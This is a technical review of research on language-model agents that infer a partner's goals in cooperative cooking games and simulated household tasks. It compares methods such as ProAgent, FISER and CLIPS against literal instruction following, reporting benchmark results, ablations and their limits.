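# Language-model agents inferring collaborators' goals in cooperative games and household tasks

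## What does it mean for an agent to infer a partner's goal?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly receives a description of a situation and chooses what to do next. Some of these agents share a task with a partner, who may be a person, a simulated person or another program. Goal inference means using the partner's actions, words or both to estimate what the partner is trying to achieve. The alternative is literal instruction following, in which the agent acts on the words of a request without estimating the goal behind them. Since 2023 researchers have built goal inference into many such agents, mostly in cooking games and simulated homes, and have measured whether it makes them better partners.

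*Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman who is tidying a room. She has put several books into a box and now asks a robot, "Could you pass that from the sofa?" Suppose the sofa holds a cushion, a remote control and a book. A robot that relies only on her words can't tell which object she means, so it has to pick one blindly or ask. A robot that infers her goal has seen her put the other books in the box, so it guesses that she wants all the books there and hands her the one from the sofa.

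People talk this way because they expect the listener to know what they are trying to do, and because short requests are less work. When the words pick out one object, inferring the speaker's goal adds nothing. Wan and colleagues mention an earlier robot system, SayCan, whose most ambiguous request was for something to clean up a spilled coke. The sponge was the only cleaning tool available, so the robot didn't need to know anything about the speaker.

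### The agent loop

A language model only reads and writes text, so it needs several other components to act in a kitchen. *ProAgent* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents an agent of this kind for a cooking game, and the agent's loop is typical.

A script first turns the game state into sentences describing where the onions and the pot are, what each player is holding, and whether the pot is empty. The language model reads this along with the rules and a record of recent steps. It writes a short analysis, including a guess at what the teammate will do next, and then names one skill (an action that lasts several steps, such as "put an onion in the pot"). If a check finds that the skill isn't possible, the model works out which precondition failed and plans again. Once a skill passes, a controller (in ProAgent, an ordinary path-search routine) turns it into moves on the grid, and the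 script describes the new state. ProAgent also compares its last guess about the teammate with what the teammate did, and replaces or flags the guess if it was wrong. *LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2023) uses much the same loop under the names memory, reasoning and grounding.

Some behaviour that looks considerate comes from parts of the loop that have nothing to do with the partner's goals. When a teammate blocks the way, ProAgent's controller finds another route. When the model has no clear plan, the controller moves at random, which happens to break deadlocks. When Zhang and colleagues removed the step that checks whether plans are feasible, the success rate dropped to 20%, so much of the agent's competence comes from that check rather than from inferring goals.

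### Four things that papers call "intention"

Papers on these agents use the word "intention" for at least four different things:

- the overall goal, such as a tidy room or as many soups as possible;
- the current subgoal or skill, such as getting the remaining books into the box, or fetching a plate;
- the next action, such as one step to the left;
- what the partner knows or believes, including what the partner thinks the agent is doing.

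In their formal version of the sofa example, Wan and colleagues separate the woman's overall goal, the subgoal she picks from it (all books in the box), and the specific task she derives from that subgoal for the robot (she should end up holding a particular book). The robot sees only her past actions and her sentence. By contrast, *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) uses "intention" for a sequence of upcoming moves, which the game displays to the human player as arrows. The sequence "right, right, up" may well mean that the AI cook is carrying its ingredient to the top-left pot, but the human has to infer that. *ToM2Vec* (2026) asks a model separate multiple-choice questions about which subtask its partner is on, what the partner will do next, and what the partner believes the model is trying to do.

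Predicting a partner's next move, inferring its goal and deciding how to divide the work are separate abilities, and an agent can get one right and another wrong. If the onions and the plates are both on the left, an agent can easily predict that its partner will step left without knowing which one the partner wants. Knowing that the partner wants soup also doesn't settle who should fetch the plate. These differences limit what a measurement can show. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), for instance, tests whether a trained agent implicitly models its partner by having it predict the next state of the kitchen and then checking where it placed the partner. This is a sensible test of whether the agent tracks its partner at all, but rather weak evidence that it knows the partner's goal.

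All of this falls under theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others. David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the phrase in a 1978 article on chimpanzees. Because the term covers all four meanings, "this agent has theory of mind" may mean only that its prompt asks it to guess the teammate's next skill. In *CEMIR vs. FISER*, Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues (2026) summarise a mathematical version, Bayesian theory of mind, as treating behaviour as the product of rational planning and reasoning back from the actions to the intention. Researchers call that backward step inverse planning, which means working out which goal would best explain what a person just did.

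### Kitchens and households

The most common test is Overcooked-AI, which Carroll, Shah and colleagues adapted from a commercial video game in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Two cooks move around a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps while the soup cooks, scoop it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery earns the pair 20 points. At every step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still or interact with whatever it is facing. A scored game usually lasts 400 steps.

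The five original kitchens, which appear often in the literature, pose different problems. Cramped Room is so small that the cooks bump into each other. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is closer to different equipment, so they do better by dividing the work sensibly than by both doing everything. Coordination Ring is a loop in which the cooks must avoid meeting head-on. Forced Coordination separates them so that neither can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, the quick way to get onions to the pot is to pass them over the counter, which isn't obvious to beginners.

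Later studies often change the rules. *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination* (2023) adds a stream of orders with deadlines, penalties for failed deliveries and a chat window. Scores from different studies therefore can't be compared without checking how many points a dish was worth.

In standard Overcooked-AI, both cooks know that the overall goal is to make soup. They are uncertain only about who does what, so an agent that "infers its partner's intention" is inferring a subgoal or a next move. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) introduces some uncertainty about the overall goal with a version in which the pair must settle on one of three salads without talking, and each salad needs an ingredient from each cook.

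Household simulators hide more from the agent, which has to help a simulated person in a shared home without seeing that person's goal. Some homes are 3D, like VirtualHome, where the Watch-and-Help test has an agent infer a goal from a demonstration. Others exist only as text, like the one in *HandMeThat* (Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum, 2023), which is built around ambiguous requests.

### Bayesian cooks before language models

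Two studies from 2020 built cooking agents that infer goals without a language model, and they are still a good guide to when goal inference helps.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Too many cooks*, gave each cook a probability for every possible allocation of cooks to subtasks, including allocations in which both work on the same one. The starting probabilities favour subtasks that the team can finish soon. After each move the cook updates them with Bayes' rule, which shifts weight towards the allocations that best predicted what everyone just did. The prediction for a cook who is working on subtask $T$ in state $s$ is

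$$P(a \mid s, T) \propto \exp(\beta \, Q_T(s,a))$$

where $Q_T(s,a)$ is the future reward that action $a$ promises towards finishing $T$, and $\beta$ sets how rational the cook assumes others to be. At $\beta = 0$ it expects random behaviour; at very high values it expects perfect choices. Having settled on the most probable allocation, each cook plans its own share of the work, with no communication at all.

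Across nine combinations of kitchen and recipe, two of these cooks finished in 35.3 steps on average. Two "greedy" cooks, each choosing whatever subtask it could complete fastest, needed 71.1. Two cooks that started with the same probabilities as the first pair but never updated them needed 37.6, so most of the improvement over the greedy pair came from the starting probabilities. Updating those probabilities by watching the partner saved about two steps with two cooks and about seven with three.

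Updating was also essential in some cases, which the averages don't show. In one kitchen a counter divided the cooks completely, and the salad recipe allowed three orders of assembly. Neither cook could finish alone, so they had to settle on the same order, and cooks who didn't learn from each other's moves managed that only by luck. Some got stuck indefinitely, one holding a plate and the other holding lettuce, each waiting for the other to put something down. Wang and colleagues also asked 45 people to watch short scenes and judge who was doing what. The model's beliefs tracked those judgements more closely than those of any of the four competing models.

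Lim, Tio and Ong (2020), in *Improving Multi-Agent Cooperation using Theory of Mind*, used a simpler design and tested it with human players. Their basic planner had access to every order and subtask but did not account for its partner's intentions. The theory-of-mind version estimated the partner's subtask from the partner's last move. If both were heading for the same subtask and the partner was closer, the agent left it to the partner.

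The study had 111 participants and five maps. Playing with the theory-of-mind planner instead of the basic one raised a human's team score by about 122 points a game. A dish was worth at most 150 points and lost one for every step of delay, so the gain was roughly one more dish. AI partners also benefited, but less. The gains were largest on maps where the subtasks lay far apart, as one would expect, since a wasted trip takes longer there. Lim and colleagues had also expected an unusually large benefit on the two maps that gave each cook different advantages, but didn't find one. Pairs of humans, who weren't allowed to speak or gesture, outscored every other combination. Some of them discovered that one player could chop onions and let the other collect them from the far side of the board, which the planners had no way of learning.

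Both methods depend on a list of subtasks that someone wrote in advance. Hosseynzadeh and colleagues call this the general weakness of the Bayesian approach, because a fixed list of goals is poorly suited to the range of things a person might say. A language model can at least generate candidate goals that nobody listed, which is much of its appeal here. In practice the difference is smaller, because ProAgent's prompt also contains a fixed menu of skills.

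### What counts as winning

Studies of goal inference compare their agents with four baselines: the same agent without a model of its partner, agents trained by reinforcement learning, humans, and agents that follow instructions literally. Outperforming one baseline is little evidence that an agent would outperform the others.

Removing the partner model from an otherwise unchanged agent gives the cleanest comparison. A partner model is whatever the agent explicitly represents about its partner, and removing one component this way is called an ablation. Zhang and colleagues ran one in the Cramped Room kitchen. The full agent scored 204, and the agent without the guess about its teammate scored 184. An agent that also skipped analyzing the scene and named a skill straight away scored 100. The guess therefore added 20 points, or one soup, and analyzing the scene added 84. The 20-point difference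 deserves some caution because the scores come from a single kitchen and have no error bars.

Agents trained by reinforcement learning learn the game by trial and error, often by playing with copies of themselves. Carroll and colleagues found that such agents scored very well with each other but far worse with a human proxy, a model trained on recorded human play. In the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, they had learned to use only the top pot, and they waited there while the human filled the bottom one. An agent can beat them just by being less rigid. Agashe and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo play Overcooked-AI with a copy of itself, and it outscored self-trained agents in three of the five kitchens without any step for reasoning about the partner. In Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and rely on each other's hints, the same model averaged about 13 points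 out of 25 even with such a step, while trained agents averaged 24. GPT-4-turbo is an old model by now, but it is still true that a high score in Overcooked-AI can come from understanding the kitchen rather than the partner's goal.

A language-model agent can also benefit from tracking its partner and still score lower than a trained agent. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that tracks which skill its partner is carrying out. In a ring-shaped kitchen, with partners who favoured plating and washing, it averaged 663 points, compared with 313 for ProAgent and 1,124 for a trained agent called GAMMA. Scores varied widely between runs, but trained agents scored higher in most of the settings.

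Human performance is also an unreliable benchmark. Human pairs performed best in the study by Lim and colleagues, but Carroll and colleagues found that an agent trained alongside a model of human play outscored human pairs in some kitchens, even though it made no explicit estimate of anyone's goal during the game. Using human proxies adds another problem because, unlike real people, a proxy does not adapt to a stubborn partner.

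In the example of the woman with the books, goal inference should be compared with literal instruction following. Standard Overcooked-AI doesn't allow this comparison because the cooks never receive a request. The comparison requires a cooking game with a chat window or a household test in which someone asks for something.

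## Does inferring intent first help with ambiguous household requests?

HandMeThat is a test of ambiguous household requests. A robot watches a simulated woman work towards a goal it doesn't know, and then she asks it for something, often vaguely.

### How HandMeThat produces a vague request

Wan and colleagues generate every episode with a program, whose design limits what the robot can infer. The program fills a text-only home with more than 200 movable objects and gives the woman a goal, such as boxing up all the books. A planner computes an efficient plan for reaching the goal. She carries out the first part, and then the program interrupts her so she can ask for help.

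Her choice of what to ask for balances the work the robot would save her against the effort of describing the job. The probability that she picks subgoal $m$ in state $s$, given her goal $G$, is

$$P(m \mid s, G) \propto \exp(3\,U_G(s,m) - 1.5\,c(m))$$

where $U_G(s,m)$ is the number of steps the help would save her on average, and $c(m)$ is the number of details in the description. "The knife in the sink" has two details, "knife" and "in the sink".

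She doesn't have to say both. To pick her words, the program uses the Rational Speech Acts model, a mathematical account of how speakers choose words with a listener in mind. The probability that she says $u$ when she means $m$ is

$$P_{S_k}(u \mid m) \propto \exp\big(2\,[\log P_{L_{k-1}}(m \mid u) - c(u)]\big)$$

The logarithm is higher for words that make a listener more likely to recover the speaker's meaning, and $c(u)$ penalises each detail she mentions. The imagined listener also reasons about why a speaker would choose those words, and this back-and-forth reasoning continues for ten rounds. If the speaker only has to slice an apple, "bring me that" may be enough, because a listener who knows this would expect her to want a knife.

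The speaker's imagined listener already knows her goal, but the robot has to guess it. Wan and colleagues made this simplification because considering every possible goal would take too much computation. As a result, the speaker sometimes leaves out information that nobody could recover by watching her.

### The four levels

Each request belongs to one of four levels of difficulty. $A(u)$ is the set of specific outcomes that fit the speaker's words, such as her holding one particular plate. $A(m)$ contains the outcomes that fit what she meant, and $A(G)$ contains those that would bring her closer to her goal. $A(r)$ contains the outcomes that fit her most likely meaning, according to a listener who knows her goal and has thought about her choice of words.

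- Level 1, where $A(m) = A(u)$. The words are enough. She asks for the plate on the dining table, and there is only one plate on it.
- Level 2, where $A(m) = A(u) \cap A(G)$. The robot also has to infer her goal. She has just put a document in a box and asks for "the dusty one". Plenty of things in the house are dusty, but only one of them is a document that still has to go in the box.
- Level 3, where $A(m) = A(r)$. The robot also has to ask itself why she chose these words. The sofa holds a book and the only coat in the room, there are more books elsewhere, and either a book or the coat would be useful to her. She asks for "that from the sofa". She could have asked for the coat by name, so she probably means the book.
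- Level 4, where $A(m) \subset A(r)$. Even perfect reasoning leaves several candidates. She needs one more fruit for a picnic, and the refrigerator holds several kinds.

The examples for Levels 2 to 4 come from the 2024 study led by Yanming Wan, who also led the work on HandMeThat.

Many requests in the first version of HandMeThat were impossible even for people. Version 2 keeps only 25 goal types and only requests to bring something. It also interrupts the woman at points where her earlier actions reveal what she will need next. About two thirds of its 116,146 episodes are at Level 2 and only 3% are at Level 1, but this mix is not an estimate of how often real people are vague.

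These changes made a crude rule work surprisingly well. Wan and colleagues had written an agent that assumes the woman wants more of whatever kind of thing she has been handling. At Level 2, it succeeded in 28% of episodes in the first version and 64% in the second. The agent has an advantage over a model that reads text because it receives an exact logical description of the room and the request. Still, much of the goal inference at Level 2 seems to amount to assuming that she wants more of the same kind of thing.

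They also measured how much it would help to be told her intentions. A simple neural network, trained to imitate correct behaviour, succeeded in 29% of Level 2 episodes. Telling it her overall goal, such as putting the groceries away, raised this to 35%. Telling it her current subgoal, such as getting the carrots into the refrigerator, raised it to 67%.

### Infer first, then plan

The method in the 2024 study is called FISER, short for Follow Instructions with Social and Embodied Reasoning. In the example of the woman with the books, it splits the robot's job into three steps:

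1. Recognise her subgoal (all books in the box) from the room, her actions and her request.
2. Recognise the task she has in mind for the robot (handing her one particular book).
3. Plan the moves: go to the sofa, pick up the book, return and hand it over. By now the robot is working from the task it has inferred, and her original wording no longer matters.

The basic version leaves out step 1 and goes straight from her actions and words to the robot's task.

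Wan and colleagues tried this on GPT-4 Turbo with four prompts, each building on the one before. The plain prompt contains a description of the room, the woman's actions, her request and an instruction to produce a sequence of moves. The domain prompt adds a reminder to open closed containers, a list of the 25 possible goals and a solved example. The intent prompt adds instructions to think step by step and to answer "Which object do you think the human is asking for?" before planning, and its solved example includes the reasoning. The last prompt adds a question about what the woman is doing, which comes before the question about the object.

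They also trained a small network of about 5 million parameters from scratch on HandMeThat episodes, so it had no general knowledge of language or homes. Its input is the state of the room, the woman's actions, her request and the results of the robot's moves so far. The network has nine blocks of layers. After the sixth block, it predicts which object she wants. The last three blocks use this prediction in place of her request to choose the robot's moves. In the version with step 1, the network also predicts her subgoal after the third block, in a fixed form such as "all, book, inside, box", and that prediction replaces the record of her actions.

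The two training methods were end-to-end training, which adjusts the whole network at once, and staged training, which uses separate networks for inference and planning. In staged training, the planning network learns from the correct tasks and relies on the inference network's guesses only during testing.

In the tests, the robot had one attempt of four or five steps, because with more time it could try every object. The table gives success rates in percent.

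| Agent | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 100 | 80 | 40 | 30 |
| "More of the same" rule | 100 | 64 | 39 | 29 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, plain prompt | 72 | 16 | 5 | 9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, domain prompt | 82 | 25 | 13 | 9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, intent prompt | 80 | 36 | 18 | 17 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, intent and subgoal prompt | 77 | 34 | 17 | 20 |
| Small model, no inference, end-to-end | 77.7 | 55.3 | 36.3 | 38.3 |
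| Small model, intent, end-to-end | 74.3 | 73.7 | 47.3 | 41.3 |
| Small model, intent, staged | 89.0 | 74.0 | 52.3 | 42.7 |
| Small model, intent and subgoal, staged | 72.0 | 74.0 | 52.3 | 51.0 |

### How much of this is due to inference?

The domain prompt and the intent prompt both give GPT-4 Turbo the list of goals and a solved example, but only the intent prompt has it infer what the woman wants, so comparing them isolates the effect of inference. With the intent prompt, success rose from 25% to 36% at Level 2, and it also rose at Levels 3 and 4. At Level 1, where her request was already clear, it went from 82% to 80%. Measuring the Level 2 gain from the plain prompt's 16% would also include the effect of the goal list and the example.

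For the small model, comparing the two end-to-end versions best isolates the effect of inference. Inference raised success at Level 2 from 55.3% to 73.7% but lowered it at Level 1 from 77.7% to 74.3%. The staged version did better still, but it also changes how the network learns. In these two comparisons, inference improved success only at the ambiguous levels, although Wan and colleagues write that recognising the robot's task improved it at every level.

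Both comparisons varied more than whether the model inferred intent. The intent prompt also included an instruction for GPT-4 Turbo to think step by step, and no other prompt included general reasoning without the question about intent, so some of the gain may come from general reasoning. The small model with inference was trained on the correct answers to its intermediate predictions, while the version without inference was not.

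The study also reports no error bars for the GPT-4 Turbo scores. If each score is based on 100 episodes, as the study's analysis of Level 2 failures was, the 11-point gap has a standard error of about 6 points. The gain appears at all three ambiguous levels, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

If these differences are accurate, though, and a robot faces a mix of Level 1 and Level 2 requests, inferring intent every time would help overall once more than about 15% of the requests were ambiguous. This holds for both GPT-4 Turbo and the small model.

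The benefit of adding the subgoal step is less clear. It made little difference for GPT-4 Turbo. In the staged small model, it raised success at Level 4 from 42.7% to 51% but lowered it at Level 1 from 89% to 72%. Wan and colleagues suggest that when the request is clear, predicting the woman's larger goal only takes capacity away from planning.

The small model's wins over people at Levels 3 and 4, in the bottom rows, don't establish superhuman social insight, because the model had trained on episodes from the same program that generated the test. Version 2 has more than 100,000 of these episodes for training. The model could learn which objects this particular simulated woman tends to ask for, while the people had only an introduction to the task. At Level 4, where the episode doesn't settle the answer, little besides that familiarity can help.

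GPT-4 Turbo also struggled with things other than intent. Even with the intent prompt, it made a planning mistake in about a fifth of the Level 2 episodes in the failure analysis. Irrelevant objects in the room also hurt its performance badly. Its success rate climbed when Wan and colleagues removed them, but stayed below 85% even when only relevant objects were left.

### Newer models

GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2023, so its scores are out of date. In October 2026, Hosseynzadeh and colleagues tested FISER's prompts on GPT-5, two smaller GPT-5 models and Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a small open model. They used 400 episodes from version 2 of HandMeThat, 100 for each level. The rival method, CEMIR, gives the model extra material instead of leading it through the woman's intentions. For each of her actions, one program writes a description of the scene and another turns the description into a picture.

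Neither method did significantly better than the other with any model at any level. This isn't very surprising, because HandMeThat's text already describes every object and the generated pictures can't add facts to it. Success depended mainly on how capable the model was and how ambiguous the request was. The main comparison is between two kinds of help, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5 still gains anything from the question about intent.

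Some evidence suggests that newer models fill in missing details without any such question. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) had models build structures out of coloured blocks. One instruction was to stack three green blocks and then build a yellow stack next to them, with no height given for the yellow stack. The natural guess is three blocks. When the speaker left out only what the context supplied, GPT-5.1 made the natural guess 98% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 92% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 89%. The models were given no examples or instructions for dealing with gaps. This task is much easier than HandMeThat, because the clue is in the same instruction and the builder doesn't have to interpret anyone's behaviour.

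For robots that learn to turn camera images and words directly into movements, training may still make a large difference. *IntentionVLA* (2025) presents such a model and tests it on direct and implied versions of six tasks, such as "Put the phone on the charger" and "My phone is out of battery". The model succeeded in 29 of 60 direct trials (48.3%) and 27 of 60 implied ones (45%). Competing models had also trained on implied requests, but they all succeeded in less than 20% of the implied trials, even though one reached 30% on the direct ones. To handle the implied requests, the robot has to know that a phone with a flat battery needs charging, but it doesn't need to have watched the person do anything.

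### Keys, doors and an unstated gem

Movement is an important clue in Instruction Inference, a task that Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025) gave to both language models and people in *Theory of Mind in Action*. The task takes place on a grid with gems, coloured keys and locked doors. Its layouts come from the work on CLIPS, a method that combines a language model with Bayesian goal inference. A simulated person walks some distance, stops and asks for help. The agent has to work out which gem the person wants, then fetch keys or unlock doors.

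In one scenario, a person stops beside a red door and says "Can you get the red key?" Reaching the gem beyond it also requires opening a yellow door, so a good helper brings both keys. A helper who took the request literally would bring only the red key and leave the person stuck at the yellow door.

Of the 20 scenarios, eight have clear requests, six have requests that leave out necessary information, and six have requests with more than one plausible meaning. Saad and colleagues tested three models with two prompts. The basic prompt explains the game and walks through two problems. The other prompt instead gives seven worked examples of the reasoning and adds rules telling the model to infer which gem the person wants. The table shows how often each model identified the person's goal and how often it got the whole plan right, in percent.

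| Model | Goal, basic prompt | Goal, worked examples | Plan, basic prompt | Plan, worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50 | 85 | 25 | 75 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60 | 80 | 55 | 70 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5 | 30 | 5 | 30 |

The 52 human participants, all students, identified the goal 80% of the time and got the whole plan right 71% of the time. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 did roughly as well when given worked examples. However, the test used just 20 scenarios, and only GPT-4o's improvements over the basic prompt were statistically significant.

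This experiment measures whether worked examples improve an agent's interpretation. Both prompts call for an interpretation, and no agent was told to follow the words literally, so the results can't show how much better inference is than literal execution.

Some of the mistakes came from taking requests literally. When the person asked "Can you unlock this red door?" and the gem was also behind a blue door, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 with the basic prompt often treated unlocking the red door as the whole task. With worked examples, they inferred that both doors had to be open. With either prompt, Gemma-3-27B handed over a requested key without accounting for what the person would do next. These cases show how literal execution fails, but not how often it fails in ordinary life, because Saad and colleagues designed the unclear scenarios so that the words alone would not be enough.

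### When the request is already clear

In HandMeThat, inferring intent first lowered the scores of GPT-4 Turbo and the small end-to-end model by only a few points on clear requests. Other experiments suggest that the drop can be much larger when an agent can't tell that a request is clear.

Saad and colleagues asked each model to label every request as clear or unclear. The models were good at noticing missing information, but they often labelled clear requests as unclear. The reported precision and recall imply that, with the basic prompt, all three models mislabelled all eight clear requests. Even with worked examples, they mislabelled four or five of the eight. Saad and colleagues think these errors hurt the rest of the models' performance with the basic prompt.

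*Situated Instruction Following* (Min, Puig and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on household requests in simulated 3D homes. The agent first explores a house, then a simulated person asks it to put an object somewhere or bring it to them. In static tasks, neither the object nor the person moves after the exploration. In moved-object tasks, the person has moved the object and mentions roughly where it is now. In moving-person tasks, the person walks off while saying something like "I will be washing my face". If the house has several bathrooms, it makes sense for the agent to watch which way the person goes before fetching anything, since it may otherwise take the object to the wrong one.

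Min and colleagues tested two agents. Reasoner uses GPT-4o and chooses a new action whenever it completes one. In moving-person tasks, it checks every 20 steps whether it has enough evidence about where the person is going, and follows the person if it doesn't. Prompter uses GPT-3.5 and makes its plan at the start, including any decision to follow the person.

When the agents could identify and handle objects perfectly, Reasoner succeeded in about 90% of static tasks in the validation houses. It succeeded in 83% of moved-object tasks in familiar houses and 68% in new ones. For moving-person tasks, the rates were 50% in familiar houses and 55% in new ones. Prompter did worse on all three types of task. With realistic vision and handling, neither agent scored above 40% on any type, so misunderstanding the person was clearly not the only problem.

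This is a comparison between tasks, though, and again there was no agent that went only by the words and ignored the person's behaviour. The drop from static to moving-person tasks shows that Reasoner had trouble with people who move, but not how a literal agent would have performed.

Reasoner succeeded in 75% of the ambiguous moving-person tasks but only 15% of the clear ones, and Prompter succeeded in 65% and 4%. Both did worse on the clear tasks because they kept deciding that they lacked evidence and following the person, even when there was only one plausible destination. Min and colleagues count a clear task as failed if it involves more than 50 steps of following, so the size of the gap depends partly on their scoring rule. The rule is reasonable, since few people would want a robot to follow them when their destination is already clear. An agent that took the request at face value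 and went straight to the object would probably have easily outperformed both on the clear tasks.

Reasoner had no such trouble with moved objects, where it succeeded in 72% of clear tasks and 77% of ambiguous ones. Its weakness was judging when to stop gathering evidence about the person.

Whether to trust an inference also depends on who is speaking. The block-building game of Bila and colleagues has a second speaker, Literal Lisa, who sometimes leaves out details that the context doesn't supply. In the version that allows questions, a correct structure earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and asking a clarifying question deducts 5, so a competent builder who asks ends up with 5 points. A guess that is right with probability $p$ earns $10p - 10(1-p)$ points on average, which is better than asking only when $p$ is above 0.75.

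The natural guess is always right with the cooperative speaker, so the builder should build without asking, but with Literal Lisa it is right for only 4 of the 12 under-specified instructions, so the builder should ask. When the models had to rate their confidence, they gave lower ratings for Lisa's vague instructions. But when they could ask questions, they asked some speakers unnecessary ones and sometimes guessed when they should have asked.

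## Can a language model and Bayes' rule infer goals better together?

In the block-building game, a builder should guess only when the guess is more than 75% likely to be right, so the builder needs an estimate of that probability. Inverse planning can supply one by scoring each goal the person might have:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions}, \text{words}) \propto P(\text{goal}) \times P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal}) \times P(\text{words} \mid \text{goal}, \text{actions})$$

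The first factor on the right, the prior, is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. The second is the probability that someone with that goal would have acted this way. A planner can compute it by working out how much each available move would help reach the goal. The third is the probability that someone with that goal, who had acted this way, would use these words. People can ask for a book in too many ways for anyone to write rules covering them all, but a language model can assign a probability to any sentence. The agent multiplies the three factors for each goal and scales the results so that they add up to 1.

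Suppose a robot thinks a woman wants either a book or a coat, with equal probability. The probability that she would act as she did is 0.8 if she wants the book and 0.2 if she wants the coat. The probability that she would word her request as she did is 0.6 if she wants the book and 0.3 if she wants the coat. Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24 for the book and 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.03 for the coat, so the probability that she wants the book is 0.24/0.27, or 8/9. It would be 4/5 based on her actions alone and 2/3 based on her words alone.

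The robot still has to decide whether a probability of 8/9 is high enough to fetch the book without waiting. Suppose that fetching an object takes 2 steps if it's the right one and 8 if it's the wrong one, because the robot has to go back. If the robot waits until it is certain, the job takes 4 steps. Fetching the book straight away, when it is right with probability $p$, takes $2p + 8(1-p) = 8 - 6p$ steps on average, which is less than 4 only if $p$ is above 2/3. At 8/9 the average is about 2.7 steps, so the robot should fetch the book straight away. If it had only her words to go on, $p$ would be 2/3 and both options would take 4 steps on average.

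FISER, by contrast, settles on one guess and plans from it, so it has no odds to weigh against the cost of a mistake.

### How CLIPS works

Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) built a full assistant, CLIPS, on this formula in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*. They tested it mainly on a version of the puzzle with gems, keys and locked doors.

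CLIPS assumes that the person makes a plan for both herself and the robot. For example, someone who wants the blue gem might plan to pick up the red key while the robot unlocks the blue door. She then does her own part, expects the robot to do the rest, and may say some of the plan aloud. With this assumption, CLIPS doesn't have to model what she thinks the robot thinks she wants. It can also treat a request as part of a plan, so the robot can fill in what she left out.

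For each possible goal $g$, a planner estimates the cost $C_g(s, a_h, a_r)$ of reaching it if the person does $a_h$ and the robot does $a_r$ in state $s$. The person's plan makes cheaper pairs of actions more likely:

$$P(a_h, a_r \mid s, g) \propto \exp(-\beta \, C_g(s, a_h, a_r))$$

As in the Bayesian cooking agents, $\beta$ sets how rational the person is assumed to be. CLIPS uses 33 values of $\beta$ instead of one fixed value, which partly allows for people who take a roundabout route.

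To score a request, CLIPS looks ahead in the plan for each goal and picks out the actions worth mentioning, such as handing over a key or unlocking a door. It then lists the commands that can be built from up to three of these actions. A language model, given 18 examples of commands turned into ordinary English, gives the probability that each command would be worded as the request was. CLIPS adds up these probabilities, weighting each one by how likely the command is under the plan.

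CLIPS updates the probability of each goal from the person's actions and words, but not from its own actions. If it included them, a robot that had stood still so far might infer that the person needed no help with their goal, because that would best explain a joint plan in which the robot did nothing.

Finally, CLIPS picks the action with the lowest cost averaged over all the goals she might have:

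$$a_r^* = \arg\min_{a_r} \sum_g P(g \mid \text{evidence}) \, C_g(s, a_h, a_r)$$

In one puzzle, the person asks CLIPS to unlock a red door, but there are two. One is on the quickest route to the blue gem, her most likely goal, but opening it would put the green gem out of reach. The other leads to both gems, and CLIPS opens that one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared CLIPS with a version that samples one goal according to its probability and plans only for that goal. That version opened the riskier door 66% of the time.

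### CLIPS against its rivals

The tests were 30 gem puzzles, each with four possible gems, and 25 household problems based on VirtualHome, each with 6 to 12 possible goals. In one household problem, a good helper brings three forks and three knives because the person has put three plates on the table and asked, "Could you get the forks and knives?"

Two of the methods compared with CLIPS are versions of it with one kind of evidence removed. The literal assistant uses a language model to find the commands that best fit the person's words, without considering their goal, then carries one out as quickly as possible. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, received the rules, the request and a picture of the puzzle. In the table, "right help" is the share of the correct helping actions, such as picking up a particular key, that the assistant chose. Plan length is relative to CLIPS, so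 1.5 means reaching the goal took 50% longer than with CLIPS.

| Method | Gems: probability of true goal | Gems: right help | Gems: plan length | Home: probability of true goal | Home: right help | Home: plan length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 74% | 97% | 1.00 | 63% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Words only | 55% | 83% | 1.26 | 37% | 96% | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 31% | 40% | 1.68 | 25% | 84% | 1.30 |
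| Literal | – | 54% | 1.55 | – | 70% | 1.48 |
| GPT-4V | 29% | 37% | – | – | – | – |
| Human raters | 67% | 85% | – | – | – | – |

No method could reach 100% for the true goal, because some problems leave the goal open.

The 100 human raters looked at the gem puzzles and judged which gems the person might want and how the robot should help. CLIPS's answers correlated with their average judgements at 0.93 for goals and 0.96 for help, compared with 0.10 and 0.11 for GPT-4V. A typical rater's answers correlated with the average at 0.85 and 0.87, so CLIPS was closer to the consensus than most of the raters were.

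CLIPS did much better than the literal assistant, which is the comparison that bears most directly on ambiguous requests, but the test's design widened the gap. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote the requests to be ambiguous or incomplete. In the gem puzzles, the literal assistant also gave no further help after carrying out its command, so the person had to finish alone. That's a fair reading of "literal", but a real person would probably have made another request.

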